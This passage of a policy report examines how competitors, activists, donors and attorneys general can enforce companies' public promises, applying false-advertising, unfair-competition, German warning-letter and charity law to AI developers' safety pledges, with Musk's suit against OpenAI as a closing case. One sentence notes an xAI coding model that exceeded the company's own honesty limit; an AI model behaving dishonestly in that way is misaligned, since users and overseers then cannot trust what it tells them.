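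The next requirement, that the statement be commercial advertising or promotion, would exclude many safety pledges. Courts commonly apply a four-factor test, which Miller describes in *Not Just for Consumers* (2011). Three of the factors are whether the statement was commercial speech, whether it was meant to win customers and whether it reached enough of the market. The fourth, that the parties compete directly, has been doubtful since *Lexmark*. The audience need not be consumers. Emails to retailers or distributors can qualify, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025), so Alder's sales presentation to hospitals probably would too.

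A safety framework is harder to sue over, because Alder wrote it mainly for governments, researchers and the public. Alder's technical reports may have further protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a dispute between makers of a drug for premature babies, an appeals court treated a journal article's conclusions on a contested scientific question as opinion rather than fact, as long as nobody had faked the data. Birch would have a stronger claim if Alder's sales staff repeated the framework's promises to hospitals.

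Birch must also show that the statement was material, meaning likely to influence what customers buy. Brattle's *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (2023) calls this the "so what question", and surveys can help answer it. Pizza Hut won a jury verdict and about $468,000 but lost both on appeal because it had no evidence that the comparisons affected which pizza people bought. Birch would need hospital buyers to say that safety influenced their choice.

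Finally, Birch must prove injury. The lost contract is good evidence, though Alder could argue that it won the contract because its price was lower. A likely loss is enough for an order to stop the advertisement, and since 2020 the Act has required judges to presume irreparable harm once a plaintiff proves a violation. Damages require firmer proof that the advertisement cost Birch money.

A judge can act within weeks and can order Alder to publish a correction. But the order would concern the advertising, so Alder could comply by deleting a sentence without changing the model. The Lanham Act therefore gives developers a reason to avoid specific safety claims as well as false ones.

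False advertising law also covers few broken promises. A sincere pledge to test future models is not false when the developer makes it, so a rival would have to show that the developer was still telling customers it ran tests that it had stopped running. A competitor could have sued xAI if xAI had told customers that all its models stayed within its honesty limit while selling the coding model that exceeded it, but the competitor would still have had to prove that the claim mattered to customers.

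### Whether these suits make advertising more honest

Nobody appears to have measured whether Lanham Act suits make an industry's advertising more truthful. The law professor Lillian BeVier argued in 1992 that competitors' interests differ from consumers', and that the suits often target advertisements unlikely to do buyers much harm. A company sues when a rival's advertising draws away its customers, which may not happen if every company in the market makes the same false claim.

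A competitor's lawsuit can end without helping customers. In 2019, for example, Sprint sued AT&T for displaying "5G E" on phones that used a 4G network. In Sprint's survey, 54% of consumers thought "5G E" was as good as 5G or better. The companies settled within three months, and AT&T kept using the label. In 2020, after another rival, T-Mobile, complained to the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, AT&T agreed to stop advertising with the term, but it kept the symbol on its phones.

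### Rivals in antitrust and whistleblower cases

Better data exist on antitrust, where competitors can sue for three times their losses. Snyder and Kauper drew on records of 1,935 private cases filed in five federal district courts between 1973 and 1983. They examined the 74 in which a company accused its rivals of horizontal restraints, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market.

Such suits are odd, because a company outside a price-fixing agreement usually gains from it, either by raising its own price or by taking customers from the conspirators. Only four of the 74 suits turned out to concern classic agreements among competitors. Another 37 alleged that a rival had shut the plaintiff out, for example through exclusive contracts or below-cost prices.

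The competitors did poorly compared with other plaintiffs who alleged horizontal restraints:

| How the case ended | Competitors (67 cases) | Other plaintiffs (183 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 37% | 21% |
| Pretrial stipulation, usually with little or no payment | 27% | 40% |
| Settlement | 9% | 24% |
| Litigation to a ruling | 27% | 15% |

Judges ruled for the defendant without a trial in ten of the competitors' 18 litigated cases. The only publicly known large settlement was $16.6 million, in a case the camera maker GAF brought against Kodak.

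Snyder and Kauper also judged whether the claims had merit. A company can rarely profit from shutting out an efficient rival unless the market has few sellers and new ones cannot easily enter. In their case-by-case account, only about five of the 37 exclusion claims plausibly met those conditions. One liquor retailer complained that it could not reach retail outlets, but its real grievance was that the supermarket chain Safeway had opened liquor stores. Diners' Club sued Air Canada to keep a credit-card contract after losing it to a competitor.

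These findings probably overstate how often competitors misuse antitrust law in general, because Snyder and Kauper reviewed only the most suspicious category of competitor suits and not the 471 others in the data. They also had to judge many cases from thin court files, using economic theories that other scholars disputed.

Competitors' false advertising suits should align better with the public interest than their antitrust suits. A rival's low price hurts a competitor but helps customers, so an antitrust plaintiff may be attacking conduct that benefits the public. To win, a Lanham Act plaintiff has to show that the advertisement deceived customers or was likely to. However, a company that mainly wants to burden its rival can partly succeed just by filing suit.

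Stricter rules on injury may not stop such suits. In 1977 the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to show harm from reduced competition, not from competition itself. Competitors' share of horizontal cases then fell from 28% to 20%, but the change in the mix of plaintiffs was not statistically significant. Snyder and Kauper point out that a competitor could respond to the requirement by adding a monopolisation claim to its complaint.

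Competitors also act as relators under the False Claims Act. Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, reports Engstrom's finding that they often succeed but recover little. Engstrom suggested that some may be suing as part of a wider business dispute, with less interest in maximising the award. Another possibility is that competitors see only the smaller frauds, such as a false statement in a bid, while employees see the large ones. Competitors' success rate suggests that many of their claims had merit, even if some were brought for strategic reasons.

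### Germany's warning letters

In Germany, no public authority generally enforces the law against unfair competition, according to a paper of the German parliament (Bundestag 2010). Instead, a competitor or a qualified association sends the offender a warning letter (*Abmahnung*). The sender describes the violation, demands a signed promise to pay a penalty for any repetition, and asks for its legal costs. If the recipient refuses, the sender can seek a court order, often within days.

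Suppose an online shop fails to tell customers about their right to return goods. A competitor's lawyer sends a letter and a bill for €1,000. The shop pays and promises to give the competitor €5,000 for each future violation. A year later, an old product page without the notice reappears, and the shop owes €5,000. The promise turns a general legal duty into a contract with one competitor, which then has a financial reason to keep checking for violations.

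The system is fast and produces far more enforcement than litigation alone would. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that businesses founded in 1912 to police unfair competition, sends 3,000 to 4,000 warning letters a year but brings only several hundred court cases, according to its *Abmahnmissbrauch* (2019). A 2009 survey cited in the Bundestag paper found that more than half of reported letters concerned unlawful attempts to restrict consumers' rights. If that is typical, many letters deal with more than technicalities.

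Nearly half of the small online sellers surveyed in Trusted Shops' *Abmahnumfrage 2019* (2019) had received warning letters. Trusted Shops, which sells legal services to online shops, blamed dubious associations that existed to collect penalties when sellers broke their promises. Sellers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true share may be lower. Ottofülling's *Das Gesetz zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs* (2022) reports that courts had found abuse in very few cases. But Ottofülling works for the Wettbewerbszentrale, and few small sellers would pay for a trial to prove abuse.

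A reform that took effect in December 2020 reduced what competitors can collect for minor violations. They can no longer recover their legal costs when they warn someone about missing information on a website. If the recipient has fewer than 100 employees, a first letter over such a violation also can't demand a promise to pay a penalty for repeating it. Courts presume abuse in some cases, for example when the number of letters is out of proportion to the sender's business, and a wrongly accused company can claim its own legal costs. Since December 2021, a competitor must also sell more than a trivial amount of goods or services to bring a claim, and a business association must have at least 75 member companies and a place on an official list.

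Rätze (2020) criticised the reform in *Gesetz zur Stärkung des (un)fairen Wettbewerbs* ("Law to Strengthen (Un)fair Competition"), a play on the law's official name. An honest competitor that finds a missing notice now has to pay for its own warning letter, so it might not send one.

It is hard to tell whether the reform worked. The justice ministry commissioned a study of whether it had halved abusive letters, and published the final report in June 2022. But the ministry acknowledges in *Evaluierung der Regelungen zur Verhinderung des Abmahnmissbrauchs* (BMJ, 2022) that lawmakers had only limited data, because enforcement happens between private parties. Without a reliable earlier count, nobody can say with confidence that abuse fell by half. The new rules on who may sue had also been in force for only six months.

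Some of the abuse may have moved to claims by people who are not competitors. In 2022 a lawyer sent thousands of letters for a client who claimed that websites had violated his privacy by loading fonts from Google's servers, and offered to settle for €170 each. Berlin prosecutors raided the homes of both men that December on suspicion of attempted fraud and extortion. The reform's limits on competitors did not apply because the client claimed to be an injured visitor.

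### Competitors and data protection

In Germany, companies can also sue competitors for breaking laws written for other purposes. A company acts unfairly if it breaks a rule meant partly to regulate market conduct and the breach could appreciably affect consumers or competitors (Fratini 2024). A competitor can then ask a court to stop the breach.

One pharmacist used this rule to sue another, the owner of the Lindenapotheke, who sold medicines on Amazon. Customers had to enter their names, addresses and orders, but the seller did not get the explicit consent that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for processing health data. Two German courts ruled for the pharmacist who sued. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR leaves enforcement only to data-protection authorities and the people whose data are involved.

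The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) that member states may let competitors sue as well. The court thought such suits could be particularly effective because they might prevent many violations, but it gave no data for this. It also held that a customer's order for a medicine counts as health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. The German court upheld the order against the pharmacy in March 2025.

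The ruling lets competitors sue, but under the 2020 reform they cannot recover the cost of a warning letter over a GDPR violation by a company with fewer than 250 employees. This limit would not protect large AI developers.

Most safety pledges are voluntary, so they would not count as laws regulating market conduct. But the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices treat breaking a voluntary code of conduct as misleading if the company advertises that the code binds it, the commitment is firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. The Seoul commitments might qualify as a code if a developer cited them in its advertising. Promises to test a model before release would then be easier to enforce than promises to "empower" safety teams.

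### Whether AI developers would stay silent

Suing a rival invites a counterclaim, which Venable describes as common in Lanham Act cases. If *q* is the chance that the counterclaim succeeds and *L* is what it would cost the plaintiff, a competitor that keeps the whole recovery and pays its own lawyers sues when

*pR* + *G* > *C* + *qL*

Suppose two developers each have a 40% chance of proving that the other's safety claim is false, and a loss would cost either of them $50 million. The expected gain from suing and the expected loss from the counterclaim are both $20 million, so they cancel out. Each developer then sues only if *G* > *C*, which requires it to have something to gain apart from winning. When rivals share the same weaknesses, the risk of a counterclaim would therefore discourage the suits most likely to be about safety, but not those brought for strategic reasons.

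A developer has more reason to sue if it is safer than its competitor. If its risk of losing a counterclaim is only 10%, the expected cost of the counterclaim falls to $5 million. With legal costs of $5 million, it can expect to gain $10 million even if *G* is zero.

The German carmakers' conduct offers some support for the fear that competitors will stay silent about each other's false advertising. In 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Each could have sent another a warning letter over false advertising. Volkswagen was also selling "clean diesel" cars with software that cheated emissions tests, a fraud exposed by university researchers and American regulators rather than by a rival. Daimler did reveal the agreement between the three companies, but to the Commission, which spared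 it a fine in return.

But companies sometimes challenge a rival's advertising even when they have similar faults themselves. American phone carriers regularly challenge each other's ads, although each has lost some of these disputes. POM pursued its case against Coca-Cola after the Federal Trade Commission ruled that POM's own health claims were deceptive, and a jury sided with Coca-Cola in 2016. These companies were fighting over claims that moved customers from one brand to another, whereas the carmakers had a common interest in avoiding expensive equipment.

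AI developers already criticise one another in public. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, including the faults they found. Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, has sued OpenAI over its founding promises. But no leading developer appears to have sued another under the Lanham Act over a safety claim.

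Fear of counterclaims is only one explanation for that. Developers rarely make specific safety claims in their advertising, and customers may care more about price and capability than about safety. A suit would also let the defendant demand the plaintiff's internal test results, which could be embarrassing even without a counterclaim.

Competitors seem least likely to sue in areas where nearly every developer is weak. Model weight security may be one such area, since most companies in the study of the White House commitments had published too little evidence of it to score any points. A developer unsure of its own security would have little reason to challenge a rival's in court.

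## Nike's labour promises and California's Unfair Competition Law

A company has a reason not to sue a rival over faults they share, but members of the public don't. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike over its public statements about its suppliers' factories. He was neither a competitor nor an employee, and he did not claim that Nike had harmed him, but California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) then let anyone sue on behalf of the general public. Voters ended that in 2004, though judges have since made suing easier again. Nonprofits relied on the UCL when they sued five AI developers in November 2026.

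### What Nike said about its factories

Subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia made most of Nike's products. In a 1993 agreement with them, Nike took responsibility for their compliance with local laws on wages, overtime, safety and the environment. From October 1996, journalists and campaigners reported that workers in the subcontractors' factories earned less than the minimum wage, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without proper protection.

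Nike replied in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), Justice Joyce Kennard lists the statements Kasky challenged. Nike had said that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were safe from abuse. Nike also bought full-page newspaper advertisements for a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

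Kasky had no inside knowledge when he alleged that Nike's statements were false or misleading. In its 2003 brief to the US Supreme Court, Nike complained that he had built his case on press reports and bore none of the costs, because his lawyers would be paid only if they won. The UCL had no equivalent of the False Claims Act's public-disclosure bar, which exists to keep out plaintiffs like Kasky.

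### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

The UCL bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and lawyers call these its three prongs. Suppose an AI developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone. Even a true statement can break the law if it misleads people.

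Under the unlawful prong, a violation of another law also violates the UCL. If a statute required outside testing, releasing an AI system without it would violate both that statute and the UCL. Private parties may be able to sue under the UCL even when the other statute gives them no right to sue, unless the legislature has barred private suits over it altogether.

The unfair prong covers conduct that no other law forbids. California's courts have used several tests for unfairness, and a common one weighs the harm to consumers against the benefits of the practice. The plaintiff would argue that skipping the outside test exposed customers to danger and benefited only the developer.

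The UCL's remedies are much narrower. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction, which orders the defendant to stop or correct the practice, and restitution, which returns money to the customers who paid it. Only public prosecutors can collect penalties, and nobody can recover damages. The UCL does not provide for legal fees, but another California statute lets a judge award them to a plaintiff who enforces an important public right. Recovering those fees can therefore be the main financial reason to sue, as it can under Proposition 65.

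### Why the First Amendment did not protect Nike

Nike's main defence was freedom of speech. A state may ban false commercial speech, but the First Amendment protects some false statements in public debate, because people who feared being sued over every mistake would say less. Nike argued that its statements were part of a worldwide debate about globalisation. Two lower courts agreed and dismissed the case.

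The California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts' decision in May 2002 by four votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Kennard considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the statements. Nike sold shoes, and its audience included university athletic departments, which bought a lot of them. In a letter to a newspaper, its communications director had urged shoppers to remember that no other company in the industry was doing more to improve its factories. Nike's statements about wages and working hours also described its own business, so it could check them. The majority concluded that these statements were commercial speech. Nike could still give its opinion on globalisation, but its factual claims had to be true.

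Justice Ming Chin objected that this handicapped one side of the debate, because Nike, unlike its critics, could face such a suit for an honest mistake about the factories. Nike argued in its brief that even if it truthfully said it tried to ensure safe conditions, Kasky could sue it for not mentioning a 1996 report of unsafe conditions at one Vietnamese factory. But a shopper who cared about Nike's assurance would probably have wanted to know about that report. An AI developer that advertises reassuring test results and leaves out a worrying one could face the same kind of claim.

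Kennard's test covers more speech than the Lanham Act, because the intended audience can include reporters and reviewers who influence buyers. A safety framework written for governments might count as commercial speech if the developer also uses it to reassure customers. A developer's claim to have tested whether a model could help with biological weapons is a factual statement about its own operations, unlike its view of how governments should regulate AI.

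### How the case ended

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in June 2003. The dismissal left the free-speech question unresolved, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky* notes. Nike then faced a trial over whether its statements were true, and settled that September for $1.5 million.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims*, the settlement money went to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories and gets part of its funding from the companies it monitors. Nike's annual revenue was $10.7 billion, so it took in the amount of the settlement about every 75 minutes. Kasky had asked for a court-approved campaign to correct the statements and for Nike to give up the money it had gained from them, but the announced settlement included neither.

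Kasky said he was satisfied that Nike had improved its factories, and his lawyer partly credited the lawsuit. The Fair Labor Association's director instead described Nike's progress as part of a wider change among clothing brands. Nobody seems to have compared Nike's suppliers with those of similar companies that had not been sued. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

### The garages and Proposition 64

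Other lawyers were using the UCL against much smaller businesses. The Trevor Law Group, a firm in Beverly Hills, allegedly extracted money from thousands of car repair shops. The Los Angeles Times' *Business Owners Rally Around Initiative to Limit Lawsuits* describes how the firm sued a family body shop in Santa Ana for operating without a licence after the state licensing office had misplaced the shop's payment. The owners said the lawyers offered to drop the case for $2,000. The family spent $10,000 fighting the suit and won.

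Paying the demand cost a shop less than winning in court, so the strength of the claim hardly mattered. A law firm could send the same demand to 1,000 shops and collect $1 million without a trial if half of them paid. It did not need a client who had lost anything, so it could look for violations first and then sue. The three lawyers at one such firm gave up their licences while facing disbarment.

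In November 2004, Californians passed Proposition 64, a measure to stop such suits, by 59.1% to 40.9%. The Civil Justice Association of California, a business-backed group that supported the measure, says in *Prop 64* that businesses spent $14.5 million on the campaign. Environmental and consumer groups opposed it, and a Sierra Club lobbyist said the UCL was the main law people used to sue polluters.

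Proposition 64 protected large companies as well as the small businesses its campaign talked about. Its backers also intended it to apply to suits already in court. In the Los Angeles Times article *Citing Prop. 64, Firms Seek to Kill Lawsuits*, the Civil Justice Association's lawyer admitted that the backers had deliberately not told voters about this intention.

Under Proposition 64, a private plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. Anyone suing on behalf of others must also meet the requirements for a class action. Kasky claimed no injury, so he could not have brought his case under these rules. Public prosecutors can still sue without showing any loss.

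### Buyers and organisations that can still sue

Voters did not define "lost money or property", and the California Supreme Court interpreted the phrase broadly in *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct.* (2011). Kwikset had labelled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although some contained screws or pins from Taiwan and others were partly assembled in Mexico. A lower court found that the buyers had lost nothing, because the locks worked and the buyers did not say that they had overpaid.

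The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to two, holding that people who bought a lock because of its label, and would not otherwise have bought it, had lost the money they spent. Even a very small loss is enough. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) quotes the dissenters' complaint that the majority was "effectively making it easier for a plaintiff to establish standing" when voters had wanted the opposite.

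A subscriber who paid $20 for a chatbot because the developer promised outside testing could meet this test. But a plaintiff who complains of a false statement must have relied on it, and this excludes most of a developer's customers because few people read a safety framework before subscribing.

*Kwikset* is also one of the few cases in which a suit clearly changed what a company did. Kwikset stopped using the labels in response to the original suit, which James Benson filed in 2000, when he did not need to show a loss. (A separate federal investigation later led to a binding order against such labels.) But Kwikset complied by removing the claim, and did not have to make its locks in America.

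Organisations gained another way to sue in 2023. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who referred too many patients outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, thought this interfered with medical judgment. The association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a guide for doctors and asking regulators to act. Justice Kelli Evans, in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* (2023), held for a unanimous court that the staff time could count as lost money or property, because the association could have used it for other work.

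The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, and the practice must threaten that mission. The time and money it spends on the lawsuit or preparing for it do not count. A group that already worked on AI safety could perhaps qualify if it dropped other projects to warn the public about a model that a developer released without a promised test.

It is uncertain whether this would work for a false safety claim. The doctors accused Aetna of breaking laws that protect medical decisions, not of deceiving anyone, and Evans noted that in cases about false statements, reliance connects the statement to the loss. A watchdog that spends money because it disbelieves a developer has hardly relied on what the developer said. The watchdog would have a better chance if the developer had broken a statute.

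Such a group would probably also have to stay in state court. Evans relied partly on federal rulings that let organisations sue over diverted resources, but in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a defendant's conduct.

### Climate and recycling goals

Nike and Kwikset had described how they made their products. Many corporate promises, including most safety pledges, are about what a company will do in the future, and courts have been less sure how to treat them.

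Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola in Washington, DC, where the consumer protection law lets some nonprofits sue without having lost money. Coca-Cola presented itself as a sustainable company and had set goals such as using 50% recycled material in its packaging by 2030. Earth Island argued that this misled consumers because Coca-Cola was one of the world's largest plastic polluters. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirations. In August 2024 the District's highest court revived it, reasoning that a stated goal can mislead people about what a company is doing or seriously intends to do. The court did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone.

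An Amsterdam court went further that March in a case against the airline KLM. The Dutch campaign group FossielVrij challenged 19 statements, many from a campaign called "Fly Responsibly", and the court found 15 of them misleading. KLM had exaggerated how much alternative fuels and tree planting could reduce the damage from flying, and some of its other claims were too vague about the environmental benefit. The court said KLM could tell customers about its climate ambitions if it did so honestly and concretely. It did not order a correction, because KLM no longer used the statements.

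US courts often protect companies by dismissing vague praise as puffery, so a developer there is safest making less precise promises. In the Dutch case, vagueness hurt KLM, so the ruling gives companies that want to advertise their good intentions a reason to be specific.

A goal is still hard to enforce in either country if the company sincerely pursues it and fails. Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals would probably count as aspiration, but the grades it gives its own progress might not. A published grade that its staff knew to be wrong would be a factual claim about the company's own work, much like Nike's statement about wages.

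### Whether companies said less

A company worried about lawsuits is usually safer saying nothing than making a false statement. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), a chocolate buyer sued under the UCL because Mars did not disclose on its labels that child or slave labour may have gone into its cocoa. A federal appeals court held that Mars had no duty to disclose this, because the use of such labour did not affect how the chocolate worked as a product.

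Nike cut back its public communications after it lost in California. It told the US Supreme Court that it had withheld its annual corporate responsibility report, stayed out of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index and declined dozens of invitations to speak. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, media organisations supporting Nike told the Court that employees at several companies were being advised not to defend themselves to journalists.

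Kennard had predicted that companies would keep talking about their factories because it helped them sell shoes, and that the risk of a suit would only make them check their facts. Nike's silence seems to contradict her prediction, but Nike was also trying to persuade the Supreme Court that the ruling suppressed speech, and withholding reports supported that argument. According to Nike (2005), the company decided to stop reporting in October 2002, the same month it asked the Court to take the case.

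Nike did not resume public reporting until April 2005, when it published a 108-page report and became the first company in its industry to name its factories, more than 700 of them. The California ruling on commercial speech was still in force, which suggests that companies could report publicly despite it. But Proposition 64 had passed five months earlier, and people like Kasky, who claimed no injury of their own, could no longer sue. Nike may therefore have resumed reporting because the risk of a lawsuit had fallen.

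The new report was also more candid than the statements Kasky had attacked. Nike had assured the public that its suppliers' workers were paid lawfully and protected from abuse. The report listed wages and harassment among the persistent problems auditors had found. The lawsuit may have made Nike more careful, though years of pressure from campaigners could have had the same effect.

In June 2024 Canada began to require companies to use recognised methods to back up claims about the environmental benefits of their business. A year later, private parties could ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil-sands companies, removed almost everything from its website just before the law took effect. In 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the new rules. That November the government proposed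 to repeal parts of the law, arguing that it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

The timing leaves little doubt that the law made these companies say less. It is harder to judge how much the public lost, because some of what disappeared may have deserved to go. The competition authority was already investigating a complaint about the Pathways Alliance's advertising, and Royal Bank said that its method of counting sustainable finance might have been inaccurate.

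Evidence on companies in general is weaker. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate advice and carbon credits, surveyed 1,400 companies and reported in January 2024 that 58% were cutting back their climate communications. Lawsuits, new regulations and hostile publicity are all possible reasons. Companies can also keep talking but promise less. Three months after the ruling against it, Coca-Cola replaced its 50% recycling goal with one of 35% to 40% by 2035, though it may have done so only because it was going to miss the old target.

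## OpenAI's founding promises: Elon Musk and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that took donations to develop AI for humanity's benefit. Charity law can hold an organisation to the purpose for which it accepted donations. Coca-Cola was free to lower its recycling goal because nobody had donated money to help reach it. Elon Musk, an early OpenAI donor who now owns a rival developer, sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose and lost. The attorneys general of California and Delaware instead negotiated safety terms with the company in 2025, and California sued OpenAI a year later.

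OpenAI's founding promise was broad. Fortune (2026), which traced the wording through OpenAI's filings, reports that the stated goal in 2016 and 2017 was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's later charter, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), adds that the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A judge would struggle to decide whether a particular model benefits humanity, but could more easily establish whether a nonprofit still controls the business and who profits from the donated assets. The legal disputes have therefore mostly been about OpenAI's structure.

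### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

Whoever holds assets given for a charitable purpose must use them for that purpose. The public is supposed to benefit, but an ordinary member of the public usually can't sue, so the state attorney general acts on everyone's behalf. Under California's law on nonprofit corporations, the charity itself, its directors and officers, and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets can also sue. The attorney general can let someone else sue as a relator, but that person doesn't get the bounty that a relator earns under the False Claims Act.

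Courts have sometimes allowed donors to sue when they gave money on stated terms. In 2005, for example, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a $1 million gift it had made for a professorship at UCLA's medical school. Musk similarly argued that he had given OpenAI money for a specific purpose, while OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder (2026). Someone who had only read OpenAI's promise and believed it would have had no such claim. Charity law therefore lets very few private individuals sue, and OpenAI's largest donors were wealthy people from the technology industry.

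### What Musk claimed and what he stood to gain

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and donated $38 million. He stopped giving directly in 2017 and left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on investors' profits. Musk started xAI in 2023 and brought his federal lawsuit in August 2024.

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity's assets into a business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023, and blamed that investment for the removal of the profit cap. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

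Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to charity, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also asked for Altman's removal from the board. One of his experts attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

Because the money would have gone to charity, Musk's own share of the recovery (*s* in the earlier rule for when a plaintiff sues) was zero, so he must have expected some other gain. Both a donor who sincerely wanted the charity restored and a competitor would have had such a gain to expect. Unwinding the for-profit would have made it much harder for OpenAI to raise money from investors, which would have helped Musk's company xAI whether or not it helped the charity.

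Musk's other dealings with OpenAI make it more plausible that competition was a motive for his donor suit. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, and OpenAI's board refused. xAI also sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an xAI engineer to steal them, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

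OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk sued only after he had founded a competitor in 2023. The Microsoft investment that, in his account, completed the breach came the same year, so the timing of the suit doesn't settle what his motive was.

### Why the jury never reached the promise

The trial in Oakland began with an advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge but does not bind her. Over three weeks, the nine jurors heard about Musk's donations, Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023, and Brockman's private journal. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, they answered the first question on the verdict form by finding that Musk had sued too late, and they left the remaining questions unanswered.

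Each claim had its own time limit. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of came before August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete until 2023, or at least that he did not know of it until then. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case over timing because the two sides disagreed about the facts, but she accepted the jury's finding immediately.

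No court therefore decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. OpenAI's defence of unclean hands, under which a court can refuse to help a plaintiff who behaved wrongly in the same matter, also went undecided. That defence might have required a closer look at Musk's conduct. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of OpenAI, tried to merge it into Tesla, and stopped funding it when they refused.

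OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive and said Musk had saved up his claims to use "as a weapon" against a competitor. Time limits do discourage people from saving up claims, but the jury found only that Musk sued too late, which he could have done for many reasons.

Short deadlines for suing also work poorly when a company abandons its promises gradually. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, later removed the profit cap and restructured again in 2025. If a donor sues at the first step, a court may decide that nothing serious has happened yet, but a donor who waits may miss the deadline. Musk had three years to bring his charitable trust claim, whereas California gives its attorney general ten.

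Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers xAI's separate case.) His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported this one.

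### What came out at trial

The lawsuit forced people at OpenAI to answer questions under oath. The most useful testimony about safety came from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee on the nonprofit's board. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two nonprofits that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, took this account from the trial transcript.

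When the restructuring went through in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed models is some evidence that it had. But he was describing his own committee, and the public still does not know which models were delayed, for how long or over what concerns. The delays may also have come before the restructuring.

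Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The lawyers at Not For Private Gain found this hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. The trial also confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier.

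Documents from the case exposed financial conflicts too. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the restructuring's first anniversary. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

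Campaigners began using evidence from the trial before it ended. On 6 May a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Musk's lawsuit gave these groups information they could not have obtained by suing, because they had no claim of their own.

None of this shows that the lawsuit made OpenAI safer. Nobody has identified a test the company ran or a release it delayed because of Musk. If the lawsuit had an effect, it was most likely on OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to drop its first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. Musk's case was then pending, but OpenAI credited discussions with the two attorneys general and civic leaders. The company had reasons to credit them rather than Musk, so his suit may still have added some pressure.

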